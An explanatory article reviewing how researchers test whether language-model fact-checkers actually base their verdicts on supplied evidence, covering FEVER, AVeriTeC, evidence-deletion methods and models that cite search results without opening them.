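# Why language models misuse supplied evidence when judging claims

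## How a language model checks a claim against evidence

Automated fact-checking uses software to judge whether statements about the world are true. Many recent systems use a large language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to generate text, to make the judgment. The system searches for sources, gives the model extracts from them, and returns the model's decision with citations so that readers can check the basis for it. This works only if the model based its decision on the extracts. Language models sometimes ignore the text they are given, misread it, or rely on it when it is false or irrelevant. Most published tests of this problem used small models or models from 2024 and 2025, so their results may not hold for the strongest models of December 2026.

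The *claim* is the statement being checked, and each extract supplied as evidence is an *evidence passage*. The *verifier* is the model that reads the claim and the passages, and the *verdict* is the label it returns.

### From search to verdict

*Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* (Deng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) uses the claim that Queen is a British rock band formed in London to show how a verifier goes wrong. The claim comes from FEVER, a large public test set. It is a good example because nearly everyone already knows the answer, and most language models can answer correctly without evidence.

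*ClaimCheck* (Putta, Devasier and Li, 2025) describes a web fact-checker that follows the usual steps. A language model first writes search queries, which for a claim about the band Queen might cover where it started and its nationality. A search engine returns web pages. The model summarises each page separately, discards unhelpful summaries, and merges the rest into a single analysis. If it finds a gap, it writes another query and repeats the process. Then it assigns a verdict and writes an explanation. With Qwen3-4B, a small open model, the whole process takes about a minute per claim.

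In this design, the verifier judges the claim from the model's own summary of the pages, so a bad summary can distort the evidence before the verifier reads it. Other designs give the verifier the source text. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) describes a verifier that reads only original passages, at most eight and 16,000 characters in total. The selection step can still leave out the decisive passage.

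Deng and colleagues write the task as a function, FC(*c*, *S*) → (*l*, *E*). It takes a claim *c* and a set of sentences *S*, and returns a label *l* and *E*, the sentences from *S* that the verifier cites.

The label is usually one of three. *LLMpedia* (2026), a project that checks encyclopedia text written by language models, defines them in its instructions to the verifier. A claim is *supported* if the evidence states it or if it follows directly from what the evidence states. It is *refuted* only if the evidence contains a positive statement incompatible with it. Everything else is *not enough information*, including every case where the passages don't mention the claim. A verifier that returns this label is *abstaining*. The instructions include an explicit rule for unmentioned claims because a verifier without it tends to treat "the evidence doesn't mention this" as "the evidence refutes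 this".

### The two main test sets

Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018), in *FEVER*, had annotators write 185,445 claims from the opening sections of Wikipedia articles. Many of the claims are deliberate alterations, such as a negation or a swapped name. In a separate step, annotators labelled each claim and, if it was supported or refuted, marked the sentences that settle it. Such human-marked passages are called the *gold evidence*. Other sentences sometimes settle the claim too. When expert annotators searched Wikipedia without a time limit, they showed that the regular annotators had found only 72% of the usable sentences. An experimenter who deletes the gold evidence may therefore leave behind another sentence that settles the claim.

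FEVER's claims are artificial. Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos (2023), in *AVeriTeC*, collected 4,568 real claims from the work of 50 fact-checking organisations. Annotators broke each fact-check into questions and answered them from web pages, where possible using pages that were online before the claim appeared. A different annotator then gave a verdict after seeing only the questions and answers. If this verdict differed from the first annotator's, new annotators repeated the work, and if the verdicts still differed, the claim was dropped. AVeriTeC has a fourth label for conflicting evidence and for claims that are technically true but leave out important context. Its labels are unbalanced because journalists mostly pick suspicious claims to check. In the development set, which researchers usually use to compare systems, 61% of claims are labelled refuted.

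### What the model already knows

A verifier already has some knowledge before it reads the passages. Augenstein (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, defines *parametric knowledge* as what a model learns in training and stores in its weights, the numbers that determine its output. This knowledge almost certainly includes the facts about Queen.

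The usual way to supplement this memory is retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system searches first and the model then writes with the search results in its input. The name comes from a 2020 paper by Lewis, Perez and colleagues, *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They connected BART, a text generator with 400 million parameters, to an index of 21 million short chunks of Wikipedia. One attraction was that a developer could update the system's knowledge by replacing the index, without retraining the model.

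With passages retrieved from Wikipedia, the system chose the right label for 72.5% of FEVER claims. BART alone, with no passages to read, scored 64.0%, only 8.5 points lower, while guessing would give about a third. Some of BART's score may come from the wording of the claims rather than from knowledge. Both systems were trained on FEVER claims, and Thorne and colleagues report that most of their annotators struggled at first to write negations that did more than insert "not", so a claim's wording may give its label away.

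A model's *prior verdict* is the verdict it gives before it sees any evidence. Researchers obtain it with a closed-book test, which gives the model the claim but no passages. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026), which covers GPT-5.1, Sonnet 5 and four smaller Japanese models, uses this test to measure what a model already knows.

### One claim and several ways to fail

Suppose the search for the Queen claim returns three sentences (the wording is only illustrative):

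1. Queen are a British rock group who formed in London in 1970.
2. John Deacon joined them later as bass player.
3. Brian May and Roger Taylor had previously played in Smile, a rock group who formed in London in 1968.

The right verdict is supported, with a citation of sentence 1.

Without sentence 1, the remaining evidence doesn't show where Queen formed or that the band is British, so the verifier should abstain. In Deng and colleagues' example, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, still judged the claim to be supported. Sometimes it cited another sentence that didn't establish the point, and sometimes it cited nothing. It appears to have answered from memory. A citation attached to such an answer is unfaithful, meaning that the cited sentence did not produce the answer.

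Misreading the evidence can produce the same output as answering from memory and then looking for something to cite. A verifier that confuses Smile with Queen will treat sentence 3 as proof that Queen formed in London, so it will return "supported" and cite sentence 3. Other misreadings change the label. If a fourth sentence mentioned that an American company released Queen's records, a verifier that misread it might treat the band as American and label the claim "refuted".

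The last failure can occur even when the verifier reads the evidence correctly. If sentence 1 were changed to "Queen are an Australian rock group who formed in Sydney in 1970", a verifier that believed it would return refuted and be wrong about Queen. Researchers call a passage that they have deliberately falsified *counterfactual evidence*, though the web also contains many false passages. Because the altered sentence contradicts what the model remembers, it also creates a *knowledge conflict*.

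### Two standards for a verdict

Whether a verifier is wrong to accept the Sydney sentence depends on what the verifier is for. The *grounding standard* requires a verdict to follow from the supplied passages alone, while the *truth standard* requires it to be correct about the world, whatever the passages contain. Once someone tampers with sentence 1, the two standards require different verdicts.

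| Sentence 1 | How the verifier decides | Verdict | Grounding standard | Truth standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | Reads it | Supported | Passes | Passes |
| Removed | Finds nothing decisive | Not enough information | Passes | Earns no credit |
| Removed | Answers from memory | Supported | Fails | Passes |
| Removed | Confuses Smile with Queen | Supported | Fails | Passes |
| Changed to Sydney | Believes it | Refuted | Passes | Fails |
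| Changed to Sydney | Answers from memory | Supported | Fails | Passes |

A verifier that confuses Smile with Queen meets the truth standard here only by luck. A verifier that abstains gets no credit under that standard because it didn't label the true claim as true, though most people would mind that less than a false verdict.

FEVER's labels follow the grounding standard. Thorne and colleagues told annotators to ask themselves what they would believe if they had only the selected sentences, and to ignore their own knowledge of the world. For the claim "Shakira is Canadian", if a sentence only called Shakira a Colombian singer, the guidance was to choose "not enough information" rather than "refuted", since a person can hold two citizenships. Thorne and colleagues also avoided the labels "true" and "false" because Wikipedia is not the only source worth consulting. Schlichtkrull and colleagues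 write that AVeriTeC's labels also relate only to the evidence that annotators found, and that they did not intend the dataset for "truth-telling".

Other researchers start from the truth standard. *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval* (2026) proposes a task in which the model judges a claim using only its internal knowledge. The proposal is partly motivated by the complaint that retrieval-based checkers put the retrieved text ahead of what the model knows. Lewis and colleagues likewise counted it as a strength that their system correctly answered 11.8% of the questions in one test set for which no retrieved document contained the answer, although those answers fail the grounding standard.

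Both positions are reasonable for some uses. Someone checking a summary against a contract wants to know what the contract says, and the model's general knowledge can only interfere. It can also interfere when facts have changed since the model's training. But someone asking whether a rumour is true gains little from a verdict that accurately reflects a hoax. Augenstein describes the question of when retrieved text should override a model's memory as underexplored. The usual labels make this question harder because a verifier can't use them to report both that the passages refute the claim and that the passages look wrong.

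An evaluation can avoid choosing between grounding and truth by scoring both. *Orbit AI* (2026), which evaluates systems that answer questions from company documents, scores correctness (whether the response contains the expected answer) separately from faithfulness (whether the available evidence supports what the response asserts), and a response can do well on one and badly on the other. Most experiments on evidence use assume a single standard, often without naming it. Researchers who delete passages and count an unchanged verdict as a failure are assuming grounding, while those who plant misinformation and count belief in it as a failure are assuming truth. A model that still supports the Queen claim after reading the Sydney sentence would therefore fail under the grounding standard but pass under the truth standard.

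### Why accuracy doesn't show whether the evidence was used

The most common measure of a verifier is label accuracy, the share of claims on which its verdict matches the annotators' label. For the Queen claim, a verifier that uses sentence 1 and one that ignores it both return "supported", so label accuracy counts both as correct.

The effect isn't limited to easy claims about famous bands. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) reports a test of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 63 AVeriTeC claims, with the same prompt throughout. The model was right on 81.0% from the claim alone and on 87.3% with gold evidence, a gain of four claims. With passages from a simple keyword search, it was right on only 38.1%. The paper concludes that retrieval is the bottleneck, which seems right if the goal is true verdicts. The drop is harder to interpret under the grounding standard, which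 requires the model to abstain when the search results don't settle a claim. Accuracy counts such an abstention as an error, just as it does a wrong verdict based on a misleading passage. The sample is also small, but the gap between 81.0% and 38.1% is too large for that to explain.

*Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* (2026) shows a similar pattern on three other test sets. Every model tested beat chance when given only the claim, and gold evidence improved their scores by at most 20 percentage points. Qwen3-32B was generally the most accurate.

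Accuracy can mislead in other ways. Putta and colleagues report that GPT-4o, given no evidence, judged 53.2% of AVeriTeC's development claims correctly, which is less than the 61.0% a program would score by always answering "refuted". The model may still hold a fair amount of relevant knowledge, as they suggest, but this score is weak evidence of it. With web search, GPT-4o reached 74.6%, but they could not restrict the search to pages older than the claim, and it often returned the fact-check from which the correct label came.

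A stricter score gives credit for a verdict only if the system also found the right evidence. The first FEVER system, a small neural network that Thorne and colleagues trained in 2018, got 50.9% of labels right but scored 31.9% under the stricter rule. AVeriTeC similarly counts a verdict only if the system's questions and answers resemble the annotators' closely enough. In the 2025 AVeriTeC competition, which was limited to open models on a single graphics card, the best system scored 33.17%, according to *The 2nd Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (2025).

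The stricter rule catches some correct verdicts that rest on invented evidence. Schlichtkrull and colleagues asked ChatGPT (GPT-3.5-turbo) about a claim that a cup of dandelion greens provides 535% of the recommended daily vitamin K and 112% of the vitamin A. It correctly answered "supported" but attributed the figures to a US Department of Agriculture statement that does not exist. The invented statement also gave a different figure for vitamin A, 338%. The rule can also be unfair, since good evidence comes in many forms. When a second group of annotators redid 100 claims, their questions and answers scored an average of 0.22 for similarity to the originals, below the 0.25 pass mark that Schlichtkrull and colleagues recommend for machines. The 2025 competition replaced the original word-matching measure with a language model that compares the evidence (*Team HUMANE at AVeriTeC 2025*, 2025).

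Even a perfect measure of that kind would not show whether the verifier relied on the evidence, because a verifier can receive sentence 1, cite it, and still decide from memory. Researchers also need to measure *evidence dependence*, the degree to which the verdict changes when the evidence changes, by altering *S* and checking whether *l* changes. Deng and colleagues did this with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, among other models, and many verdicts did not change after the cited sentences were removed. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) removed the gold evidence for 300 AVeriTeC claims and left only passages about other claims. Their verifiers, which ran on four open models, still reached a decision on 7% to 14% of the claims. The researchers do not treat all of those decisions as plain errors, because a model can be right from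 memory.

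## Tests of whether a verdict depends on the evidence

Researchers test whether a verdict depends on the evidence in five main ways. From weakest to strongest, they give the model the claim alone, compare its accuracy with and without evidence, give it a different set of search results, replace the search results with gold evidence, or delete the sentences that the model cited. The weaker tests mostly show whether the model could have judged the claim without the evidence, which papers sometimes confuse with whether it used the evidence it had.

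### The claim alone

A claim-only (closed-book) test asks a model to label claims without seeing the evidence. If the right label depends on the evidence, accuracy should fall to roughly the level of guessing. In *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) ran this test on FEVER by training BERT, a small language model that reads text and assigns labels, on the claims alone. It labelled 61.7% of claims correctly, against 33.3% for guessing, and came within about eight percentage points of NSMN, a leading system that did read the evidence.

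Much of this success came from the wording of the claims. Of the training claims containing "did not", 83% were labeled "refuted". To estimate how much came from knowledge instead, the researchers trained a simpler classifier on the claims twice. It scored 57.3% when it started with word representations learned from a large body of text, which carry some knowledge of the world, and 54.1% when it started with random ones, so knowledge added only about three points. A modern language model contains far more knowledge than those word representations did, so the estimate doesn't apply to one.

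A claim's wording predicts the verdict even better when claims labelled "not enough information" are removed. In *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020), a claim-only version of RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, scores 61.50% on FEVER with all three labels and 79.09% with only "supported" and "refuted". With evidence, the scores are 88.93% and 92.24%. Leaving out the third label cuts the apparent benefit of evidence from 27 points to 13, which matters because some later tests also leave it out.

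Schuster and colleagues also built a test set in which a claim's wording doesn't reveal its label. For example, they started with the claim "Aristotle spent time in Athens" and a passage about his years at Plato's Academy. They then wrote an opposite claim, that he did not visit Athens, and an opposite passage, in which he never went there. This gives four claim-passage pairs, with each claim supported by one passage and refuted by the other. NSMN scored 81.8% on ordinary FEVER claims labeled as supported or refuted, but 58.7% on the newly written pairs, where guessing gives 50%.

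A classifier can also take the opposite shortcut and ignore the claim. Hansen, Hansen and Chaves Lima (2021), in *Automatic Fake News Detection*, collected claims from the fact-checking sites PolitiFact and Snopes, with ten Google search snippets for each. Their classifiers often did best when given only the snippets. On PolitiFact, BERT's macro F1, a score that gives every label equal weight, was 0.359 with the snippets alone, 0.292 with the snippets and the claim together, and 0.282 with the claim alone. Apparently the search results for false claims look different from the results for true ones. A classifier that relies on that difference depends heavily on the evidence but doesn't check the claim against it. As Hansen and colleagues point out, it would have to give "the earth is round" and "the earth is flat" the same label if the search returned the same snippets for both.

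They also ran an early deletion test, removing the snippets a few at a time. The simpler classifiers that read both claim and snippets got worse quickly, while BERT's performance hardly changed.

These results led to datasets on which a model must use the evidence to do well. In *Get Your Vitamin C! Robust Fact Verification with Contrastive Evidence*, Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay (2021) found over 100,000 edits in Wikipedia's history that changed a fact. One edit, for example, raised the reported sales of Toyota's Prius from 4.7 million to 5.264 million. The old sentence refutes the claim that the Prius sold more than 5 million and the new one supports it, although the two sentences are nearly identical. With further pairs that annotators wrote, the dataset, VitaminC, has over 400,000 combinations of claim and evidence. A classifier trained on FEVER changed its verdict in only 56% of cases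 where the evidence required it. Adding VitaminC to its training raised this to 86%.

A large language model can verify claims without being trained on FEVER's labels, so quirks of wording probably matter less for it and knowledge matters more. Bakke and Heggelund (2025), in *(Fact) Check Your Bias*, gave 500 AVeriTeC claims to Llama 3.1 8B without any evidence. It abstained on 47% of them, while the same model inside a full fact-checking system, with search results, abstained on 2.4%. Of the 133 claims that the model refuted from memory, the full system also refuted 108, or 81%. Because the full system refuted two thirds of all the claims, the two would often have agreed even if memory was not driving the verdicts.

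The basic weakness of claim-only tests is that they can't show whether a model uses the evidence it is given, only whether it can judge the claim without it. Someone who already knows that Queen are British may still read a passage about the band and rely on it.

### The same claims with and without evidence

A more direct test is to give the same model each claim twice, once with the evidence and once without. If the model uses the evidence, it should be more accurate with it, at least on claims it would otherwise get wrong.

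Upadhyay, Erickson and McGuinness (2026), in *Evidence Grounding vs. Memorization*, found that supplying evidence made two models more accurate on 300 claims from FactKG. The dataset's evidence comes from DBpedia, a database of facts extracted from Wikipedia, and each piece is a short record that links two things, such as a person and that person's spouse. With these records, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy rose from 71.67% to 84.33%, and GPT-4.1-mini's rose from 74.67% to 84.00%. Neither gain is likely to be due to chance.

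The net gain understates how often the evidence made a difference. With GPT-4.1-mini, the evidence corrected 49 wrong answers and made 21 correct ones wrong, so at least 70 of the 300 answers changed. With GPT-4o-mini, it corrected 63 and made 25 wrong. The unchanged answers don't show whether the verdict depended on the evidence, because the evidence and the model's memory may have agreed.

Most of the improvement came from 70 unusual claims, out of 300, that only assert that something has a certain property, such as "Keith Haring had a predecessor". Without evidence, the model took this to be about artistic influence, but the dataset's label depends on whether DBpedia records a predecessor for Haring, which general knowledge of art won't reveal. On the other 230 claims, the published counts imply gains of only about six points for GPT-4o-mini and five for GPT-4.1-mini.

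The prompts also differed in more than the evidence. The prompt with evidence included examples of step-by-step reasoning and told the model to reason only from the records. The claim-only prompt asked for an answer from memory and invited an educated guess if the claim was vague. Some of the gain may come from those differences. Every answer given with evidence cited specific records, about six on average. Upadhyay and colleagues read this as a sign that the model was engaging with the records, but they acknowledge that a citation doesn't prove the answer depends on the cited record.

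Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026), in *AfrIFact*, report weaker and less consistent effects. Their dataset contains more than 18,000 claims in ten African languages and English, some about health and others about culture and news. These are the average scores for the African languages, without any worked examples in the prompt:

| Model | Claims | Without marked evidence | With marked evidence |
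|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Health | 82.5% | 78.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | Culture and news | 79.6% | 81.9% |
| Gemma-3-27B | Health | 60.7% | 58.2% |
| Gemma-3-27B | Culture and news | 59.0% | 67.4% |

Some individual results changed much more than the averages. On culture and news, the marked evidence lowered GPT-5.2's accuracy in Twi from 91.5% to 78.0% and raised it in Zulu from 69.2% to 82.0%.

Azime and colleagues suggest that models often rely more on internal knowledge than on the evidence. Their experiment gives that conclusion little support, because the "without evidence" prompt still contained the whole document from which annotators had taken the evidence. The other prompt only added a separate copy of the decisive sentences. This copy would not help a model that had already read the document carefully, or one that ignored the evidence in both places.

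Many of the open models also scored close to 33% in both conditions, which is what guessing gives with three labels. Researchers can learn little about how a model uses evidence if it can't do the task. AfriqueQwen-14B initially scored near chance, but three worked examples in the prompt lifted it well above that level. The marked sentences then raised its score by about nine points on health and eleven on culture and news.

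Accuracy can also stay the same while verdicts change. Azime and colleagues found that marking the evidence in health documents led to fewer false "supported" verdicts but more abstentions. Effects like these can cancel out when averaged over all claims.

### A different set of search results

Changing which passages the verifier receives is closer to real use, where a slightly different query can return different pages. Bakke and Heggelund did this with HerO, an open fact-checking system. HerO has a language model write an imaginary fact-checking article about the claim, then searches for real text that resembles it. Using Llama 3.1 8B throughout, they asked for an article that supported the claim, one that refuted it and a balanced one. Each article led to its own search and verdict.

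They measured the overlap between two sets of search results, *A* and *B*, with the Jaccard index, which is the number of documents in both sets divided by the number in either:

J = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|

The Jaccard index of overlap between the evidence sets ranged from 0.42, for the supporting and refuting searches, to 0.56, for the refuting and balanced ones. If two sets are the same size, each shares 2J/(1 + J) of its items with the other, or 59% for an index of 0.42 and 72% for 0.56. Bakke and Heggelund therefore understate the overlap when they describe about half of the evidence as unique to each condition.

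The share of claims given each verdict hardly changed. Compared with ordinary HerO, the supporting search shifted four percentage points from "refuted" to "supported". In the other two conditions, no verdict's share changed by more than 0.8 points.

This result does not show that the verdicts came from memory, because a good verifier could produce it too. If both searches find a page that settles the claim, the verdict should stay the same however much the other pages differ. Bakke and Heggelund suggest this explanation, and also that different documents may have had much the same meaning. The supporting search was also less one-sided than they intended, because the model refused to write at least one of the supporting articles for 94 of the 500 claims.

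Totals also hide changes to individual verdicts. If ten claims move from "supported" to "refuted" and ten others move the other way, the totals stay the same. The researchers trace one claim, about a politician's links to a hospice company, through all four versions of the system, which gave it three different verdicts. A more informative version of this test would count changes claim by claim and record whether each new set of passages still settled the claim.

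### Gold evidence in place of search results

Gold evidence gives the verifier what it needs, so a wrong verdict can't result from a failed search unless the annotators made a mistake. A correct verdict is harder to interpret, because gold evidence usually supports the same verdict that a well-informed model would give from memory. In the test of Claude Opus 4.8 described earlier, the model judged 51 of 63 claims correctly without evidence, so gold evidence could correct at most 12 verdicts.

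One test is to keep the gold evidence and change the claim so that the right answer changes. Aarnes and Setty (2026), in *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification*, did this with real claims about numbers. One claim gives the US unemployment rate in February 2020 as 3.5%, which the evidence confirms. They changed the figure to "six percent" and left the evidence alone, so a verifier that compares the claim with the evidence should now answer "false".

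Across six kinds of change, GPT-5.4 Pro gave the right answer for 74.0% of the true claims that had become false, and Gemini 2.5 Flash for 73.9%. One questionable kind of change accounts for much of this seemingly poor performance. The researchers replaced the number in a claim with # symbols and counted the claim as false, but GPT-5.4 Pro agreed only 17% of the time. It isn't obvious whether a verifier should call a claim with a missing number "true" or "false" when those are the only choices. Without these cases, GPT-5.4 Pro's score works out at about 87%.

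The score can also mislead in the other direction, because a verifier that answered "false" to everything would get 100% on the changed claims. GPT-5.4 Pro may lean toward "false", since it accepted only 78% of the original true claims even with gold evidence. The measure used for VitaminC is better here because it counts whether the verdict changes between two versions of the same case. A model that remembers the unemployment rate can also reject "six percent" without reading the evidence. VitaminC changes the evidence instead of the claim, so a model that answers from memory can't be right both times.

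### Deleting the sentences the model cited

Deng and colleagues go further and delete whatever the verifier says it relied on. They call the method Fact-Ablated Evaluation. It works as a loop:

1. The verifier receives the claim and a set of sentences, *S*⁰. It returns a verdict and a list of cited sentences, *E*⁰.
2. The researchers delete the cited sentences, which leaves *S*¹ = *S*⁰ \ *E*⁰.
3. The verifier judges the same claim again from *S*¹ and cites new sentences, *E*¹.
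4. The researchers delete those too, and repeat the process for a fixed number of rounds.

For example, if the verifier still supports the Queen claim by citing the sentence about Smile, the next round removes that sentence too. This test improves on deleting gold evidence because it removes the sentences the verifier itself cites. If a cited sentence played no part in the verdict, deleting it will leave the verdict unchanged.

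The method has three scores. Let *a*₀ be the verifier's accuracy before any deletion and *a*₁ to *a*₄ its accuracy after each of four rounds, all measured against the original label. A verifier that correctly abstains after a deletion therefore counts as inaccurate, so a steep fall in accuracy is the desired result.

- Immediate Sensitivity: IS = 1 − *a*₁/*a*₀
- End-State Retention: ER = 1 − *a*₄/*a*₀
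- Ideal Offset: IO = 1 − (*a*₁ + *a*₂ + *a*₃ + *a*₄)/4

Higher scores are better on all three measures, despite the names of the last two. IS measures the share of the original accuracy lost after one deletion, and ER measures the share lost by the end. IO averages over the rounds but doesn't divide by the starting accuracy, so it gives higher scores to verifiers that were less accurate to begin with. Suppose two verifiers ignore the evidence and never change a verdict. If one is right 90% of the time and the other 50%, their IO scores are 10% and 50%.

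Deng and colleagues tested four models from 2024 and 2025 without any special training. The models' scores on FEVER are below, in per cent. The accuracies after deletion are calculated from the formulas.

| Model | Accuracy at start | After one round | After four rounds | IS | ER | IO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 80.78 | 20.1 | 1.3 | 75.15 | 98.33 | 90.72 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct | 83.19 | 27.5 | 3.8 | 66.95 | 95.45 | 84.98 |
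| GPT-4o-mini | 87.24 | 39.3 | 19.0 | 54.91 | 78.21 | 71.27 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 83.08 | 46.7 | 26.7 | 43.79 | 67.85 | 62.83 |

Llama-3.1-8B responded least to the deletions. It initially judged 83.08% of claims correctly, and its IS of 43.79% means that it kept 56.21% of that accuracy after the first deletion. It therefore still gave the original label on about 47% of claims (0.5621 × 83.08 = 46.7) without the sentences it had cited. The same calculation with ER gives about 27% of claims after four rounds (0.3215 × 83.08 = 26.7).

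Models differ a great deal in how much their verdicts depend on the evidence they cite. GPT-4o-mini had the highest accuracy before any evidence was deleted, but it depended on its citations less than Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, which had the lowest. Choosing between the two by label accuracy would therefore favor the model that more often keeps its verdict when the cited evidence is gone. Models rarely switched between "supported" and "refuted" after a deletion. On FEVER they did so in 1% of cases or fewer, so nearly all of the drop in accuracy came from abstentions.

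### Whether the surviving verdicts come from memory

Deng and colleagues attribute the surviving verdicts largely to parametric knowledge. That is plausible for claims as familiar as FEVER's, but the deletion scores alone don't establish it.

The main difficulty is that good evidence may remain in the document. Llama-3.1-8B cited only 69.4% of the gold sentences on FEVER in its first answer, so nearly a third were still there when it answered again. The document may also contain usable sentences that the annotators missed. A verifier that keeps its verdict because another sentence supports it meets the grounding standard. Deng and colleagues accept that the annotations are not exhaustive and that this makes it hard to separate use of evidence from recall. They also note that a low IS can mean that the model cited the wrong sentences.

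Leftover evidence probably doesn't explain the differences between models. All four cited a similar share of the gold sentences, between 65% and 70%, so deletion should have left them with similar amounts of evidence. Yet after one round, Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite kept the original label on 20% of claims and Llama-3.1-8B on 47%. Llama may have kept more labels because it answered from memory or because it generally tends not to abstain.

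The experiment can't show whether a model abstains when it should or just abstains a lot, because it leaves out every claim labelled "not enough information". A verifier that abstains too readily would lose some accuracy with all the evidence present but do very well on the deletion scores. Results on Climate-FEVER, a set of claims about climate change, hint at this. Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite labelled only 48.6% of those claims correctly with all the evidence present, yet its IO was 94.12%. Including claims that had no decisive evidence from the start would distinguish the two behaviours.

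The first round seems to be a particularly poor measure of memory on SciFact, a set of scientific claims with research abstracts as evidence. After one deletion, Llama-3.1-8B kept the original label on about 43% of claims, nearly as many as on FEVER. After four rounds, it kept the label on fewer than 6%, compared with 27% on FEVER. If its first-round verdicts had come from memory alone, deleting more sentences shouldn't have mattered so much. It seems more likely that for many of them the model relied on text still in the abstract, or at least needed something that looked like support. The low final figure fits the idea that the model remembers fewer scientific findings than facts from Wikipedia, but abstracts are short, and four rounds may leave little text.

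So the 27% on FEVER is better evidence of memory than the 47%. Even that figure is uncertain, because the loop can get stuck. Deng and colleagues report that in late rounds the verifier often cites sentences that don't exist. That leaves nothing to delete, so the next round repeats the same input, and a model that answers consistently will give the same verdict. Part of the plateau at the end may come from this. An invented citation is a reason to doubt the answer, but it doesn't prove that the document contained no support.

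Deng and colleagues have other evidence for their explanation, including measurements of the model's internal activity, and they use deletion to train verifiers as well as to test them. One way to make the behavioural test more decisive is to supply only passages about something else, as Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues did, so that there is almost no chance of overlooking support for the claim. Their verifiers reached a decision on a smaller share of claims than the 27% here, but the models and claims differed, and AVeriTeC's claims are probably harder to answer from memory.

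Another option is to record the prior verdict for every claim before running the deletion loop. If memory explains the surviving verdicts, they should be more common among claims the model already gets right with no evidence. If they are just as common among claims it gets wrong or abstains on, leftover sentences or misreading would better explain them.

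## Evidence that is retrieved but never opened

Most of the tests described so far supply the verifier with passages. A chatbot with web search has to find its own passages, and it can reach a verdict without reading any of the pages it finds.

Such a model works in a loop. It writes a query, and the search tool returns a list of results, each with a title, a web address and a snippet, which is a short extract from the page. The model can then open a page, search again or answer. Opening a page adds its text to the model's input. If the model answers without opening any pages, the snippets are its only evidence, but it can still cite the pages.

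In *Retrieved but Not Read*, Walters, Chen and Toni (2026) give an example from GPT-5.6 Luna, the lightest of OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models. They gave it the date 8 August 2026 and asked whether Alex Chriss was the CEO of PayPal. Luna ran one search, restricted to PayPal's own website, got 18 results and opened none of them. It answered that the claim was accurate and cited an article on paypal.com. The article was out of date, because Enrique Lores had taken over as CEO on 1 March.

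### A test with facts that had just changed

Walters and colleagues needed claims that a model's memory would get wrong. They collected 225 facts that changed after 16 February 2026, the latest training cutoff that any of the developers gave. Each fact has an outdated value and a current one. For example, the footballer Bernardo Silva moved from Manchester City to Real Madrid. Other facts concern drug labels, company revenues, deaths, changes of senior officers and the classification of chemicals as carcinogens. They call an answer *stale* if it gives the outdated value. As a control, they added about 120 facts that had not changed.

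The prompts about these facts take several forms. Some are open questions, such as which club Bernardo Silva plays for. Others are claim checks, where the model judges whether "Bernardo Silva plays for Real Madrid CF" is accurate, or judges the same sentence with his old club. Fact-sheet checks put one outdated line among true ones. Other prompts call for a quotation or a citation.

Luna first answered using its normal live search. It searched every time but opened no page in 53.6% of cases. The researchers then repeated the test with frozen search, which returned the same ten saved results for each fact whatever the model typed. They made sure these included the page with the right answer. Luna took this test along with five open-weight models, one of them both with and without step-by-step reasoning. The table below gives the results in per cent, and its last two columns cover all the kinds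 of prompt.

| Model | Open questions answered correctly | Answered without opening a page | Cited a page that contradicts the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, live search | 93.5 | 53.6 | 2.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 91.8 | 9.9 | 1.0 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 94.4 | 13.4 | 1.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 92.4 | 2.6 | 3.6 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 95.4 | 7.9 | 3.7 |
| gemma-4-31b | 92.0 | 64.6 | 4.9 |
| gemma-4-31b with reasoning | 89.6 | 56.5 | 6.4 |
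| qwen3-8b | 85.8 | 76.0 | 9.4 |

Without search, the models judged 46% to 58% of the claims correctly, which is about what guessing would give. Frozen search raised that by 27 to 42 percentage points, and accuracy on open questions reached 85.8% to 95.4%. So the failures are a minority of answers, even for the smallest model. But the accuracy figures leave out abstentions, which makes models that abstain often look more accurate. The 85.8% for qwen3-8b is 133 correct answers out of 155, although frozen search covered 223 facts.

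Luna's failure rates in live search may also be lower than in ordinary use. Most prompts required the model to end with a fixed answer line, which usually included the option "cannot verify". People don't normally give a chatbot that option. In a separate check without search, adding the answer line cut Luna's acceptance of false claims by 17.5 points.

### Whether skipping the page causes the error

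Models made more mistakes when they relied on search snippets without opening a page. In frozen search, 6.4% of the answers based only on snippets were stale (87 of 1,366), compared with 1.3% when the model opened and cited a page (8 of 632). Citations that contradicted the answer were also more common, at 6.4% compared with 2.3%.

This is only an association, because the models chose which pages to open. Whatever led a model to skip a page may also have led to the mistake. The models that opened the fewest pages, Qwen3-8b and both versions of gemma-4-31b, were also weaker in general. They answered most prompts from snippets and had the lowest accuracy on claim checks. Pooling them with stronger models would produce some gap in accuracy even if opening a page made no difference.

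The questions also differed in difficulty. In frozen search, models tended to fail on the same prompts that Luna had failed in live search. For example, when asked for sources for a fact sheet, models failed to flag the stale line in 16 of the 23 cases (70%) where Luna had not flagged it, but in only 103 of the 394 (26%) where Luna had.

Sports facts were especially hard to answer from snippets. Among the open models, 20.2% of snippet-only answers about sports were stale (53 of 262), compared with 2.1% of answers that cited an opened page (1 of 48). Search results about a player who has just moved contain a lot of old news. The old club appeared in the snippets for 70% of the sports facts and the new one for 72%, so a model often saw both. For drug labels, the snippets contained the new wording for only 8% of the facts, so a model usually had to open the label to answer properly.

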